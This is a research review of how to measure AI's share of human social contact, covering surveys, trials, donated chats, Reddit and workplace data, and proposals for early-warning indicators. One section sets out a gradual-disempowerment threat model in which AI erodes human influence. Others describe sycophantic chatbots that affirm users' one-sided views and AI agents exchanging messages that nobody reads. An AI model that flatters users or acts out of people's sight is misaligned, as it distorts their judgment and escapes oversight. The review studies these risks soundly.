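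Schoolwork may explain much of this time. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 children using the same monitoring app typed into AI apps. A language model assigned themes to each "app-day", meaning all the messages one child sent to one app in one day. Children used AI as a tool on 62% of app-days, while 6% included friend-like conversation and 8% romantic role-play. An app-day could have more than one theme. Those with role-play or emotional support contained more words, so counting days understates these themes' share of the text. The researchers excluded apps such as Snapchat, where a chatbot is only one feature.

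A study of paid survey-takers found a similar gap. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, collected chat histories and work records from 408 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They matched chats to submissions by time and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to each submission. ChatGPT had helped 68% of the workers at least once, but with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The most active 5% of AI users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

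The 68% is also more vulnerable to error than the 1%. The workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. If the model wrongly flagged one submission in 1,000, it would raise the share of assisted submissions by only about 0.1 percentage points. But a worker who made 1,750 submissions without using AI would have an 83% chance of being flagged at least once and counted as having "ever" used it. The more exchanges a study observes per person, the more a few mistakes can inflate its count of people who have ever used AI.

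### What people hide, forget and fail to notice

Surveys often underestimate AI use because people are embarrassed about it. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 62% of 180 users said they had hidden their AI use from someone. This suggests that many people would rather not discuss their use, though it doesn't mean that 62% would lie in an anonymous survey.

*Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. If both answers were accurate, they should match on average, because every student is also someone else's peer. When the researchers asked undergraduates to explain the gap, the students mostly cited shame and the fear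 of seeming incompetent. KQED notes that the students may also have overestimated their peers' use. A student who sees ChatGPT open on a few laptops in the library may conclude that everyone uses it.

People also misremember how much they use their phones. In *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex*, teenagers estimated that they used their phones for 185 minutes a day, while software on the phones recorded 298. People can misjudge what they use a chatbot for, too. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 52 people and found that they underestimated how often they asked AI to make personal judgments and decisions for them. Participants were often surprised when they saw a report on their use.

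People may most easily overlook their use of AI for small tasks. In an experiment, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared what people said they would do with what they did. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% used it when they had to do the task. Choosing a word for a text message is a similarly small task, so surveys may miss light editing more often than long conversations with a chatbot.

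Much AI is also built into other products. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 1% named writing and editing, and 1% named customer service assistants. People asked a general question about "using AI" may therefore not think of features such as suggested replies.

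Surveys are even less able to measure AI use by the people respondents talk to. A person can only report that a friend used AI if the friend admits it or the person can tell from the text. In an experiment by Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), participants correctly judged whether a text came from a person or an AI 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Surveys of recipients would therefore measure how often people suspect AI use more than how often it happens.

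### List experiments

A list experiment is meant to reduce embarrassment by letting people report sensitive behavior without revealing whether they did it themselves. People in one group see three harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. People in a second group see the same three plus the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.20 true statements and the second 1.34, the sensitive statement is true of about 14% of the second group. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used this method in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* to study cheating with AI among Vietnamese undergraduates.

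Separately from their analysis of chat histories, Sehgal and colleagues ran a list experiment with 2,500 Prolific workers in the US, the UK and Canada. The sensitive statement was that the person had used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The list experiment put the share at 14.2%, compared with 11.3% among workers who were asked directly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The list estimate was also less precise, with an interval from 9.7% to 18.7%, even though it used four times as many people as the direct question.

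The chat histories suggest that both figures are far too low. Of the people who gave their histories, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if the same 68% of them had used it for a study, then at least 43% of all the surveyed workers had done so. Even if half of the 68% were false alarms, the figure would still be 21%. Some workers may have distrusted the list experiment and concealed their use anyway. But a worker who had help with three of 1,750 submissions over three years could easily have forgotten, and a list experiment cannot correct for that. *The Social Desirability Atlas* also warns that such techniques can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

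### Diaries, time-use surveys and donated data

Diaries rely less on memory than surveys do. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people kept a diary for two weeks and answered 12 questions after each conversation in which they sought emotional support from AI. The researchers asked for at least three entries and sent reminders every two to four days. This design is good for learning why people confide in AI, but it cannot estimate what share of their conversations involve AI, because it left out conversations with people and the three-entry minimum may have encouraged extra entries.

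To estimate AI's share of conversation time, researchers could send prompts to participants' phones at random times, asking what they were doing and whether they were talking with a person, an AI or nobody. If participants were talking with a person at 200 of 5,000 prompts and with an AI at 10, AI's share would be 10 ÷ 210, or about 5%. Random prompts would miss most messages that take only seconds to send, so researchers would need to count those separately.

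National time-use surveys have large, carefully chosen samples, but the American survey has no code for talking with AI. If it had one, and 5% of people talked with AI on an average day, about 300 of the 6,100 people interviewed in 2025 would have reported it. That would be enough to estimate the share to within about half a percentage point. Interviewers would also have to ask about secondary activities, which the survey leaves out. In Elon's survey, 39% of companion users had used AI when bored or while doing something else, such as driving or preparing a meal.

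Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. European data protection law lets people request a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect the ChatGPT histories of 300 users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) paid users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their histories. Software on each participant's device removed personal details before the histories were shared. This sample covers countries that most surveys of AI use neglect, but it includes only people on a crowdsourcing platform who were willing to share their chats.

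Donated chats may overstate how much the average user confides in AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the companion app Character.AI that shares its title with Elon's report, compared 237 people who donated their chats with those who did not. Donors were more likely to be single and disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot, although the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for the difference.

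Like company records, donated chats don't show how much the donor talks with people. Sehgal and colleagues could calculate a share because they had a record of every submission, with or without AI. A study of social life could do something similar by collecting people's chat histories along with the number of messages and calls on their phones. It would not need the content of those messages, which would protect the privacy of the people who wrote back.

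### Questions that would give a share

A survey could come closer to measuring the share of social interaction that AI mediates by asking about specific recent exchanges. The three questions below, which cover messages, conversation time and personal advice, would need testing before anyone relied on them.

1. "Look at the last ten messages or emails you sent to other people. In how many did an AI write, suggest or reword any part? Include suggested replies and anything an AI sent for you. Do not count spelling corrections. About how many messages and emails did you send yesterday?"
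2. "Yesterday, about how many minutes did you spend talking or messaging with other people? About how many did you spend talking or messaging with an AI for company, for personal advice or to talk about your life?"
3. "Think of the last time you wanted advice or comfort about something personal. Who or what did you turn to first: someone you know, a professional, an AI, something else, or nobody?"

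Looking at sent messages helps people remember, and may reveal some that an AI agent sent without their noticing. The number of messages sent yesterday is necessary because some people write far more than others. If person i sent mᵢ messages yesterday and AI helped with kᵢ of their last ten, the estimated share is

share = Σ(mᵢ × kᵢ ÷ 10) ÷ Σmᵢ

Suppose one person sends 5 messages a day and had AI's help with 6 of their last 10, while another sends 95 a day and had no help. The average share per person is 30%, but AI helped with only about 3 of the 100 messages the two send each day, or 3% of all messages.

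The second question gives a share of conversation time, although people's estimates of minutes are rough. The third is about a single occasion, which people should remember better than a typical month. If 1,000 people answer, 800 of them turned to anyone or anything, and 80 of those 800 chose an AI first, then AI's share of these first requests is 10%. Unlike Pew's 10% for emotional support, this figure would rise if the same people began to ask AI first more often.

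None of these questions can show whether the friend who replied used AI. Researchers could find out by recruiting pairs of people who write to each other and asking each of them the first question about the messages they exchanged. Each person would report only their own use, and the combined answers would cover both sides of the conversation.

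## Whether talking to AI replaces talking to people

Suppose someone has 90 exchanges with other people each month, then starts using a chatbot and has 10 more with it. Someone else used to have 100 exchanges with people each month, but has replaced 10 of them with chatbot exchanges. A survey or chat log from one month would give an AI share of 10% for both, even though the first person talks to people as much as before and the second has lost a tenth of their contact with people.

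Substitution means that an exchange with AI takes the place of one with a person. Its extent can be expressed as a displacement rate:

displacement rate = human exchanges lost ÷ AI exchanges

The rate is 0 for the person who kept all 90 human exchanges and 1 for the person who went from 100 to 90. It is negative if AI leads to more human contact. For example, someone who rehearses a difficult conversation twice with a chatbot and then has it with their boss, instead of staying silent, gains one human exchange for two with AI, so their rate is −0.5. The rate can exceed 1 if, for example, an employee who asks AI for help instead of a colleague also stops having lunch with that colleague.

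It is hard to know how many human exchanges there would have been without AI. Americans were already spending less time together before chatbots arrived, so a decline over time is weak evidence that AI replaced human contact. Estimates from customer support have the same problem. Salesforce's AI resolved about 11 conversations for each support case that disappeared, a displacement rate of about 0.09 cases per AI conversation, but the true rate is higher if the number of cases would otherwise have grown.

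### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who use AI talk to others more when they stop using it. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

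Those who gave up AI for two weeks reported more frequent in-person interactions than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. They also became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Working time did not change detectably.

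Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical help from AI removes small reasons to contact people, such as asking a relative for a recipe. But when participants described how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change. Some of the extra contact may therefore have come from spending less time on a device, and giving up other software might have the same effect.

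This is the strongest evidence of substitution in everyday life, because the study randomly assigned people to give up AI. It still relies on self-reports from participants who knew which group they were in. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey compared with 74% of the one-day group, who stood to earn a much smaller bonus. If the most sociable people in the one-day group were too busy to finish, the comparison would exaggerate the effect. Reweighting the data to account for dropout gave similar results.

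Giving up AI did not reduce loneliness more among heavier daily users than among lighter ones, as it should have if AI simply took up time they would have spent with people. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become a larger part of their routines. The effects are measured in standard deviations, not numbers of conversations, so they can't be used to calculate a displacement rate. The effects of quitting for two weeks also may not be the reverse of the effects of starting. Someone who has just lost a tool may make a special effort to see friends, but that effort would fade after a few months.

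### Users of companion apps

Replacement seems most likely on companion apps, where many people go specifically to talk. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey reported spending less time with people in person. The standardised coefficient was −0.17, which means that a user one standard deviation above average in chatbot intensity would be expected to spend 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. The coefficients were similar for using chatbots as companions (−0.14) and confiding in them (−0.15). These relationships are weak, since a correlation of −0.17 would account for about 3% of the variation in time with people.

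The researchers then fitted a path model in which chatbot use affects time with people, and time with people affects well-being. Multiplying the coefficients for these two steps, −0.17 and about 0.14, gives an indirect association of about −0.02 between intensive chatbot use and well-being.

The direction of each step is an assumption that the model cannot confirm. The study surveyed participants twice but asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so it cannot show that anyone's human contact fell. Users who dropped friends for a chatbot would produce the same association as users who lost touch with friends after moving to a new city and then turned to a chatbot. The second explanation is plausible, since *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) cites evidence that people with smaller social networks are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. Asking about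 time with other people in both surveys would show whether it fell most among those whose chatbot use grew. Even then, an illness or a break-up could have caused both changes.

Measuring time "in person" adds some uncertainty because it leaves out phone calls and messages, so it would miss much of the human contact of someone whose friends live far away. Also, almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who had used chatbots most intensively were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure. They also counted 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use, but leaving these people out did not change the findings.

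### Whether people come to choose AI over a person

Trials can avoid the problem of lonely people choosing chatbots. In Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, and they could choose both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

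The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked:

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI: before, after | Would choose a human: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Every group used ChatGPT, so the overall change can't be compared with a group that went without AI. Comparing topics is more informative. Relative to the group that discussed non-personal topics, the preference for AI in the group that discussed personal topics rose by 12.8 percentage points, and its preference for humans fell by 8.8 points. The topic of conversation therefore seems to matter more than whether people use AI daily.

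The personal group started out 11 points more willing to choose AI, a larger gap than chance would usually produce in groups of about 330. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the analysis, so different kinds of people may have remained in each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but this may not have removed every difference between the groups.

The trial also measured whom people said they would choose to talk to, not whom they later talked to. Someone who becomes willing to confide in both a friend and ChatGPT may not speak to the friend any less. The fall in the share choosing a human is better evidence of replacement, but 72% of the personal group still said they would choose a human.

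In two shorter experiments in the same paper, participants talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI preferred AI to a stranger for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Preferences can therefore move in either direction. People who talked to a stranger found them less judgmental than they had expected, which someone who always confides in AI would not discover. But strangers are a poor proxy for friends, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether AI can draw people away from those they already know.

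*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial that looked at time with others as well as preferences. Over three weeks, most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal topics with an AI every other day. Some had a sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views, and others had a neutral one. The two groups showed no detectable difference in time spent with other people, but those with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Because this comparison is between two kinds of AI, it does not show whether using either one reduced human contact.

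The same paper suggests how replacement might begin. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI made people feel more strongly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, that they had already talked enough about their problem. Someone who feels that way may not call a friend that evening. Over three weeks, though, the effect on satisfaction was clearer than any effect on time, and counting exchanges would not have detected it.

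Earlier research on loneliness seems to conflict. Zhang and colleagues cite studies, including one by De Freitas and colleagues, in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and others that associate companion use with greater loneliness. Both findings could be right, because a chatbot may comfort someone for an evening while regular use reduces their time with friends. The two-week experiment, in which giving up AI reduced loneliness, compared ordinary AI use with going without it, so it did not test whether people feel less lonely after an hour with a companion than after an hour alone. Loneliness is also a poor measure of whether AI replaces human contact, since people can feel less lonely while seeing fewer people.

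### Questions to strangers online

Public forums keep years of records, so if people take their questions to AI instead, the records can show a fall in posts. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after ChatGPT came out. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* cites two estimates of the fall. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated 25% relative to other websites, and Xue and colleagues estimated an average of 14%. The 25% may not all be due to AI, because comparing Stack Overflow with other websites doesn't rule out other causes that affected only Stack Overflow.

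The study found no such fall on Reddit. It compared 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. From December 2021–May 2022 to the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities. The 95% interval excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

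The researchers also ran the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. This check mattered most for communities built around curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. Their posts had already been falling by about 18% a year before ChatGPT's launch, and fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after it. Someone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT a decline that had begun years earlier.

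Steady post counts could hide a fall in human posts if AI-written posts had replaced them. Where earlier research found a fall on Reddit, the smallest was 8.3%, which would leave human posts at 91.7% of their expected level. At the bottom of the new study's interval, total posts are at 96.6% of their expected level. AI would then have to have written an extra 5.1% of posts in the advice communities (1 − 91.7 ÷ 96.6) to hide an 8.3% fall in human posts.

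To check, the researchers compared detector scores for 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25. The AI-written share rose by an estimated 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, depending on which AI model they used to calibrate the detector. These estimates are below 5.1 points, but with three of the four models the interval extends above that figure, so a hidden fall is unlikely but not ruled out. The study found no relative rise in AI-written comments, but its detectors could not reliably recognise replies from DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2, so people may still be asking questions on Reddit and receiving more AI-written answers than the study detected.

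Relative to the hobby communities, the number of posts in the advice communities was 24% higher in 2024–25 than in 2021–22. This doesn't prove that AI encouraged people to ask for advice there, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and changed how it presented search results in the same period. But it makes a large delayed fall in advice posts less likely.

The subject of the questions does not fully explain the difference between the sites, because Burtch, Lee and Chen, whom the study cites, found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. Stack Overflow has stricter posting rules, so people may take borderline questions to AI instead. Reddit users may also want to hear from someone who has been in the same position. For example, a chatbot can explain the law to a tenant who is arguing with a landlord, but it can't offer the experience of having been a tenant.

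### Colleagues and co-authors

At work, AI can replace informal questions to colleagues that no company would log. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 office and other knowledge workers to imagine a series of work situations, some with AI help and some without, and rate how likely they were to seek a colleague's help. AI lowered their intention to ask by an average of 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

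The effect was largest for brainstorming (−0.41), followed by checking a piece of work (−0.26). It was smaller and not statistically significant when people wanted reassurance (−0.17) or were looking up information (−0.12). AI is good at looking things up, but this was also the task for which participants were least inclined to involve a colleague, so there was less contact for AI to replace.

These are intentions in imagined situations, and someone who expects to ask less may not do so when a deadline approaches. Each participant also saw situations both with and without AI, which may have revealed what the researchers were comparing. Still, the results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that people interacted more when they could not use AI, and that some of them turned to colleagues for help.

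Company data show a different pattern for email and meetings. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool that can summarise and draft emails. It cut the time regular users spent on email by 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, but they replied to about as many email threads as before and spent as long in meetings. Email contact therefore fell by almost a third if measured in minutes but hardly changed if measured in threads. AI may have written more of the text in these emails without replacing the exchanges between people.

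That experiment took place at an early stage, when few of the workers' colleagues had Copilot. It also recorded only activity in Microsoft's software, so it would not have detected a drop in visits to colleagues' desks. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) gives some idea of what people lose if AI replaces a teammate. Teams of two people devoted a 23% higher share of their messages to interpersonal matters than teams of a person and an AI, although the people working with AI sent more messages overall.

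Scientists' publications are a public record of whom they work with. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined the publications of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. In 2025, the average author had collaborators from 5.2 fields, compared with the 4.4 predicted from earlier trends. Before 2023, authors whose recent papers contained more signs of AI writing had about as many collaborators as similar authors, and afterwards they had moderately more. These results show no sign that AI is replacing co-authors.

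Work within teams may be changing, however. The researchers also analysed statements of who did what in 137,120 papers and found that, after 2022, co-authors reported narrower sets of tasks and shared fewer of them. If one person writes the code and another the text, they have fewer reasons to discuss either. But these statements do not record conversations, and two people who share a task may never speak. The study is also descriptive, and Zheng and colleagues found that heavier users of AI writing had already worked across more fields before ChatGPT, so the differences between authors partly reflect who adopted AI.

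### How AI could add to human contact

AI cannot replace a conversation that would never have taken place. A carer who is awake at 3 a.m. may have nobody to call, and someone with an embarrassing problem may have decided to tell nobody. Shi and colleagues note that people often want support from a person but cannot get it because they are isolated, nobody is available, or they fear being judged. When people in these situations talk to a chatbot, the AI share rises without reducing human contact, at least at first. The trial's results suggest a later risk that people will get used to confiding in AI and continue when a friend is available.

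AI could also help people prepare to talk to each other. Someone might practise asking for a pay rise, or get help wording an apology they would otherwise have put off. Haupt's *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* quotes two experts. Rachel Wood, a specialist in cyberpsychology, believes that conversations with neighbours and in clubs and faith communities "are being rerouted into chatbots". Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab asks whether AI limits people's ability to express themselves or improves it. A trial of whether practising with AI leads people to talk to each other more would need to count their later conversations, because they could feel more confident without having any more of them.

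Many users report such benefits. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions in posts from seven Reddit communities, and 73% of them featured support. People who treated the AI as a coach credited it with personal growth and practical help, but a quarter of these interactions also showed signs of disruption to their lives, such as damage to offline relationships or personal goals. The posts suggest that the same kind of use can help one person and isolate another, but they do not measure how much human contact anyone had, and people who post about AI companions are not typical users.

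There is better evidence that the design of an AI tool matters. In Chow and colleagues' study, people's intention to ask for help was 0.31 points higher when they had used AI in a workspace that colleagues could see than when they had used it privately. Participants explained that colleagues would already know the context and could see that they had tried. If the AI situations were split evenly between the two kinds, visible use lowered the intention to ask by about 0.09 points compared with no AI, and private use lowered it by about 0.39.

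AI can also lead people to human conversations. The Reddit study cites research by Zhang, Cui and Zhang in which Google's AI search summaries raised comments in affected Reddit communities by 12%, with no detectable change in the number of posts. A summary that links to a discussion may bring in someone with something to add, which a chatbot that answers the question completely does not do.

People who gave up AI for two weeks reported more in-person contact on average, which suggests that these benefits are not AI's main effect on everyday contact. However, 8.8% of their answers described worse or mixed social interactions. The study also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who depend on it to communicate. AI could therefore reduce contact for most ChatGPT users while increasing it for a minority, such as people who struggle to put their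 thoughts into words.

### Which channels show replacement

AI most clearly replaces talking to people in customer service, where companies use it to handle contacts that employees used to take, although some of those customers would otherwise have read a help page. It has probably also replaced some exchanges on Stack Overflow, but how many is uncertain. One randomised experiment suggests that ChatGPT replaces a small amount of everyday in-person contact among people who use it mainly for practical tasks.

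There is no detectable replacement of human contact in advice-seeking on Reddit, in email and meetings in the early Copilot experiment, or in the number of co-authors in science. In these settings, AI can do much of the writing while people stay in contact with each other, so a rising share of AI-written text would be a poor measure of how many human exchanges have been lost.

The evidence is weakest for confiding in others and asking colleagues questions, two of the main ways people get feedback from one another. Trials have changed what people say they would do, and people who chat more with AI companions see others less, but neither result shows how many conversations AI has replaced. Researchers could find out by assigning some people to use AI and others to go without it, then counting both groups' conversations with friends and colleagues.

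## Using these measures as early warning

An early warning would have to show that people are losing feedback from one another while they could still do something about it. No current measure can do this. Most of them count AI text or traffic, which can increase even while people advise and correct each other as much as before. A small decline in a detector's accuracy can also look just like a real increase in AI text. The most promising candidates record when a person is missing from an exchange, for example when a customer has no way to reach an employee.

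### How people could lose influence without noticing

The main case for an early warning comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to keep running. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without trying, because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. Governments funded by oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could have a similar effect much more widely as it takes over work, administration and the production of culture.

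AI can replace human contact without any single step being alarming. A company might use AI to summarise complaints, then to draft the answers, then to send them, and finally to decide who gets a refund. Each change saves time and the managers keep their formal authority, but by the end nobody at the company hears from unhappy customers. Competitors that keep people involved may lose business. Companies can also spend their profits from AI on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

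Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition between ideas, customs and values that spread from person to person. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but only up to a point, because a community ruined by an ideology could no longer pass it on. AI can repeat an idea no matter how much the idea harms people, so that limit could weaken.

Everyday feedback on ideas fits this account, although Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss it separately. If someone suspects that a colleague is plotting against them, a friend who knows them both might say that the colleague treats everyone that way, and the person might drop the idea. A chatbot that has heard only one side may agree, and the person may then act on the belief or pass it on. One such case matters little, but if most people tried out their ideas on AI first, AI would strongly influence which ideas survived, even if everyone felt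 well advised.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage, in which people lose work to other people who use AI before they lose it to independent AI systems. AI-assisted work could displace work people do alone if it is cheaper, even if it reflects human values less well.

To detect disempowerment in culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring:

- the proportion of widely consumed content that people, and not AI, mainly created
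- how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are
- how the ways in which culture spreads change as AI becomes more common
- how well AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasively or create ideologies
- how much influence AI products have on their users in practice

They also call for early-warning indicators of harmful feedback loops between the economy, culture and politics. But they leave open where the tipping points lie and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

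Existing data come closest to the measure of widely consumed content, but they cover web pages in general, including those few people read. Visokay and colleagues found that sites with few links from important sites accounted for 79% of the growth in the AI-written share of the web between December 2021 and August 2026. The AI-written share of what people read may therefore be well below the share of all pages, though links are only a rough guide to readership.

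### The objection that people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as passive, with each change reinforcing the next while nobody resists. Past responses to new technology give reasons to expect resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Psychologists have also found that people often try to restore a freedom they value when they feel it is threatened.

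Jedlička also doubts that events would follow the same course everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the US, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. The course could also change if people who expect powerful AI organise to stop it before it arrives.

The criticism is strongest for changes that people can see, such as losing a job. Feedback can disappear less visibly. Weavers knew when they had lost work to power looms, but people may not know when a friend asks a chatbot for advice instead of them, and the friend may be pleased with the answer. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues do expect some resistance, but they argue that competition will tend to displace those who resist and that limits on AI will mostly delay these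 changes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that dependence on AI need not mean disempowerment, and reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It also notes that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. An indicator should therefore record whether people can still step in, as well as how often they let AI act.

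If Jedlička is right about resistance, a good warning could look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the predicted harm. For example, a survey might show that people are confiding in each other less, and the decline might then stop because newspapers reported it and schools and employers responded. Researchers would need to record the trend before the response and compare places that responded with places that did not. Differences between countries would make that comparison easier.

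### What a leading indicator needs

A leading indicator is a measure that moves before the harm it is meant to warn of. To be useful, it needs five things.

1. A link to the harm. There should be evidence that when the indicator rises, people later receive less correction from each other.
2. Lead time. The indicator has to move early enough for people to respond.
3. A baseline. Without measurements from before the change, nobody can tell whether a figure is unusual.
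4. A threshold fixed in advance. Otherwise, people who are worried and people who are not can each choose a level that suits them.
5. A known false-alarm rate. This is how often the indicator would cross the threshold if nothing had changed.

The link between these measures and the harm is the hardest to establish, because researchers have no data tracking the harm itself over time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to the same gap in military AI, where people might give up control so gradually that nobody notices until it is gone. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests that studies following the same systems over time could then detect it earlier. For social feedback, researchers could ask the same people each year whether anyone had recently told them they were wrong, and whether they changed anything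 as a result. They could then check whether people who began to rely on AI in one year reported less correction in the next.

### Four candidates

| Candidate | Baseline | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of peer reviews | Reviews from before ChatGPT | Reviewers who use AI only to polish their wording |
| Customer contacts with no route to a person | None, but test calls could create one | Temporary staff shortages |
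| People whose first confidant is an AI | Close to zero before chatbots | People who would otherwise have told nobody |
| Exchanges between two AI agents | Close to zero until recently | Trivial tasks, such as finding a meeting time |

Peer review has the best baseline and, unlike the other three, is a formal system of correction. But AI was already involved in over half of the reviews at one large conference in 2025, so peer review can no longer warn that the change is starting. It might still give other fields some warning if researchers adopt AI earlier than most people. It would be better to track the share of reviewers who let AI judge the paper than the share of reviews with AI wording, because many reviews with AI wording still contain the reviewer's own opinion.

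A contact with no route to a person is easy to define and test for. This measure matters for public offices as well as companies. Kulveit and colleagues see officials' discretion as one thing that keeps governments tied to people's needs. A clerk can notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case, but only if the applicant can reach the clerk. However, this indicator would give little advance warning, because by the time many organisations offer no route to a person, many people will already have lost that contact.

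The first-confidant measure could shift earlier, since people may change whom they would ask before they see their friends less. The better indicator is a fall in the share who turn first to a person, because the AI share alone would be misleading. Suppose that 60% of people with a personal problem first turn to another person, 5% to AI and 35% to nobody, and that a year later the AI share is 15%. If the extra 10 points came from those who used to tell nobody, people confide in each other as much as before. If they came from those who used to ask a person, the share who turn first to a person has fallen from 60% to 50%.

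Exchanges between AI agents could give the earliest warning because they are still new. They also create the clearest risk that nobody on either side reads what was said. But only the companies that run the agents could count them now, and they would need to separate scheduling from matters people used to argue over, such as a disputed bill or a shared holiday.

### More AI does not always mean less correction

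A message polished by AI can still reflect its sender's judgment. Sharma and colleagues make a related distinction between losing a skill and losing control. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but can still go where they want. Similarly, a manager who relies on AI to phrase criticism may still decide what to criticise.

Suppose 100 replies to colleagues' drafts are sent in each of two offices. In the first, AI polishes 60, but people decide what all 100 say. In the second, agents write and send 20 that nobody reads first, and people write the other 80 without AI. The AI-mediated share is 60% in the first office and 20% in the second, even though the first has lost no human judgments and the second may have lost 20.

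Detectors could make this comparison even more misleading. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested them on scientific abstracts. Pangram's detector flagged 80% of abstracts from 2023–2025 that an AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero's flagged 49%. Detectors flagged fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten texts that software had then disguised. At those rates, Pangram would flag about 48 of the first office's polished replies, but fewer than one of the second office's 20 delegated replies if the agents disguised their style.

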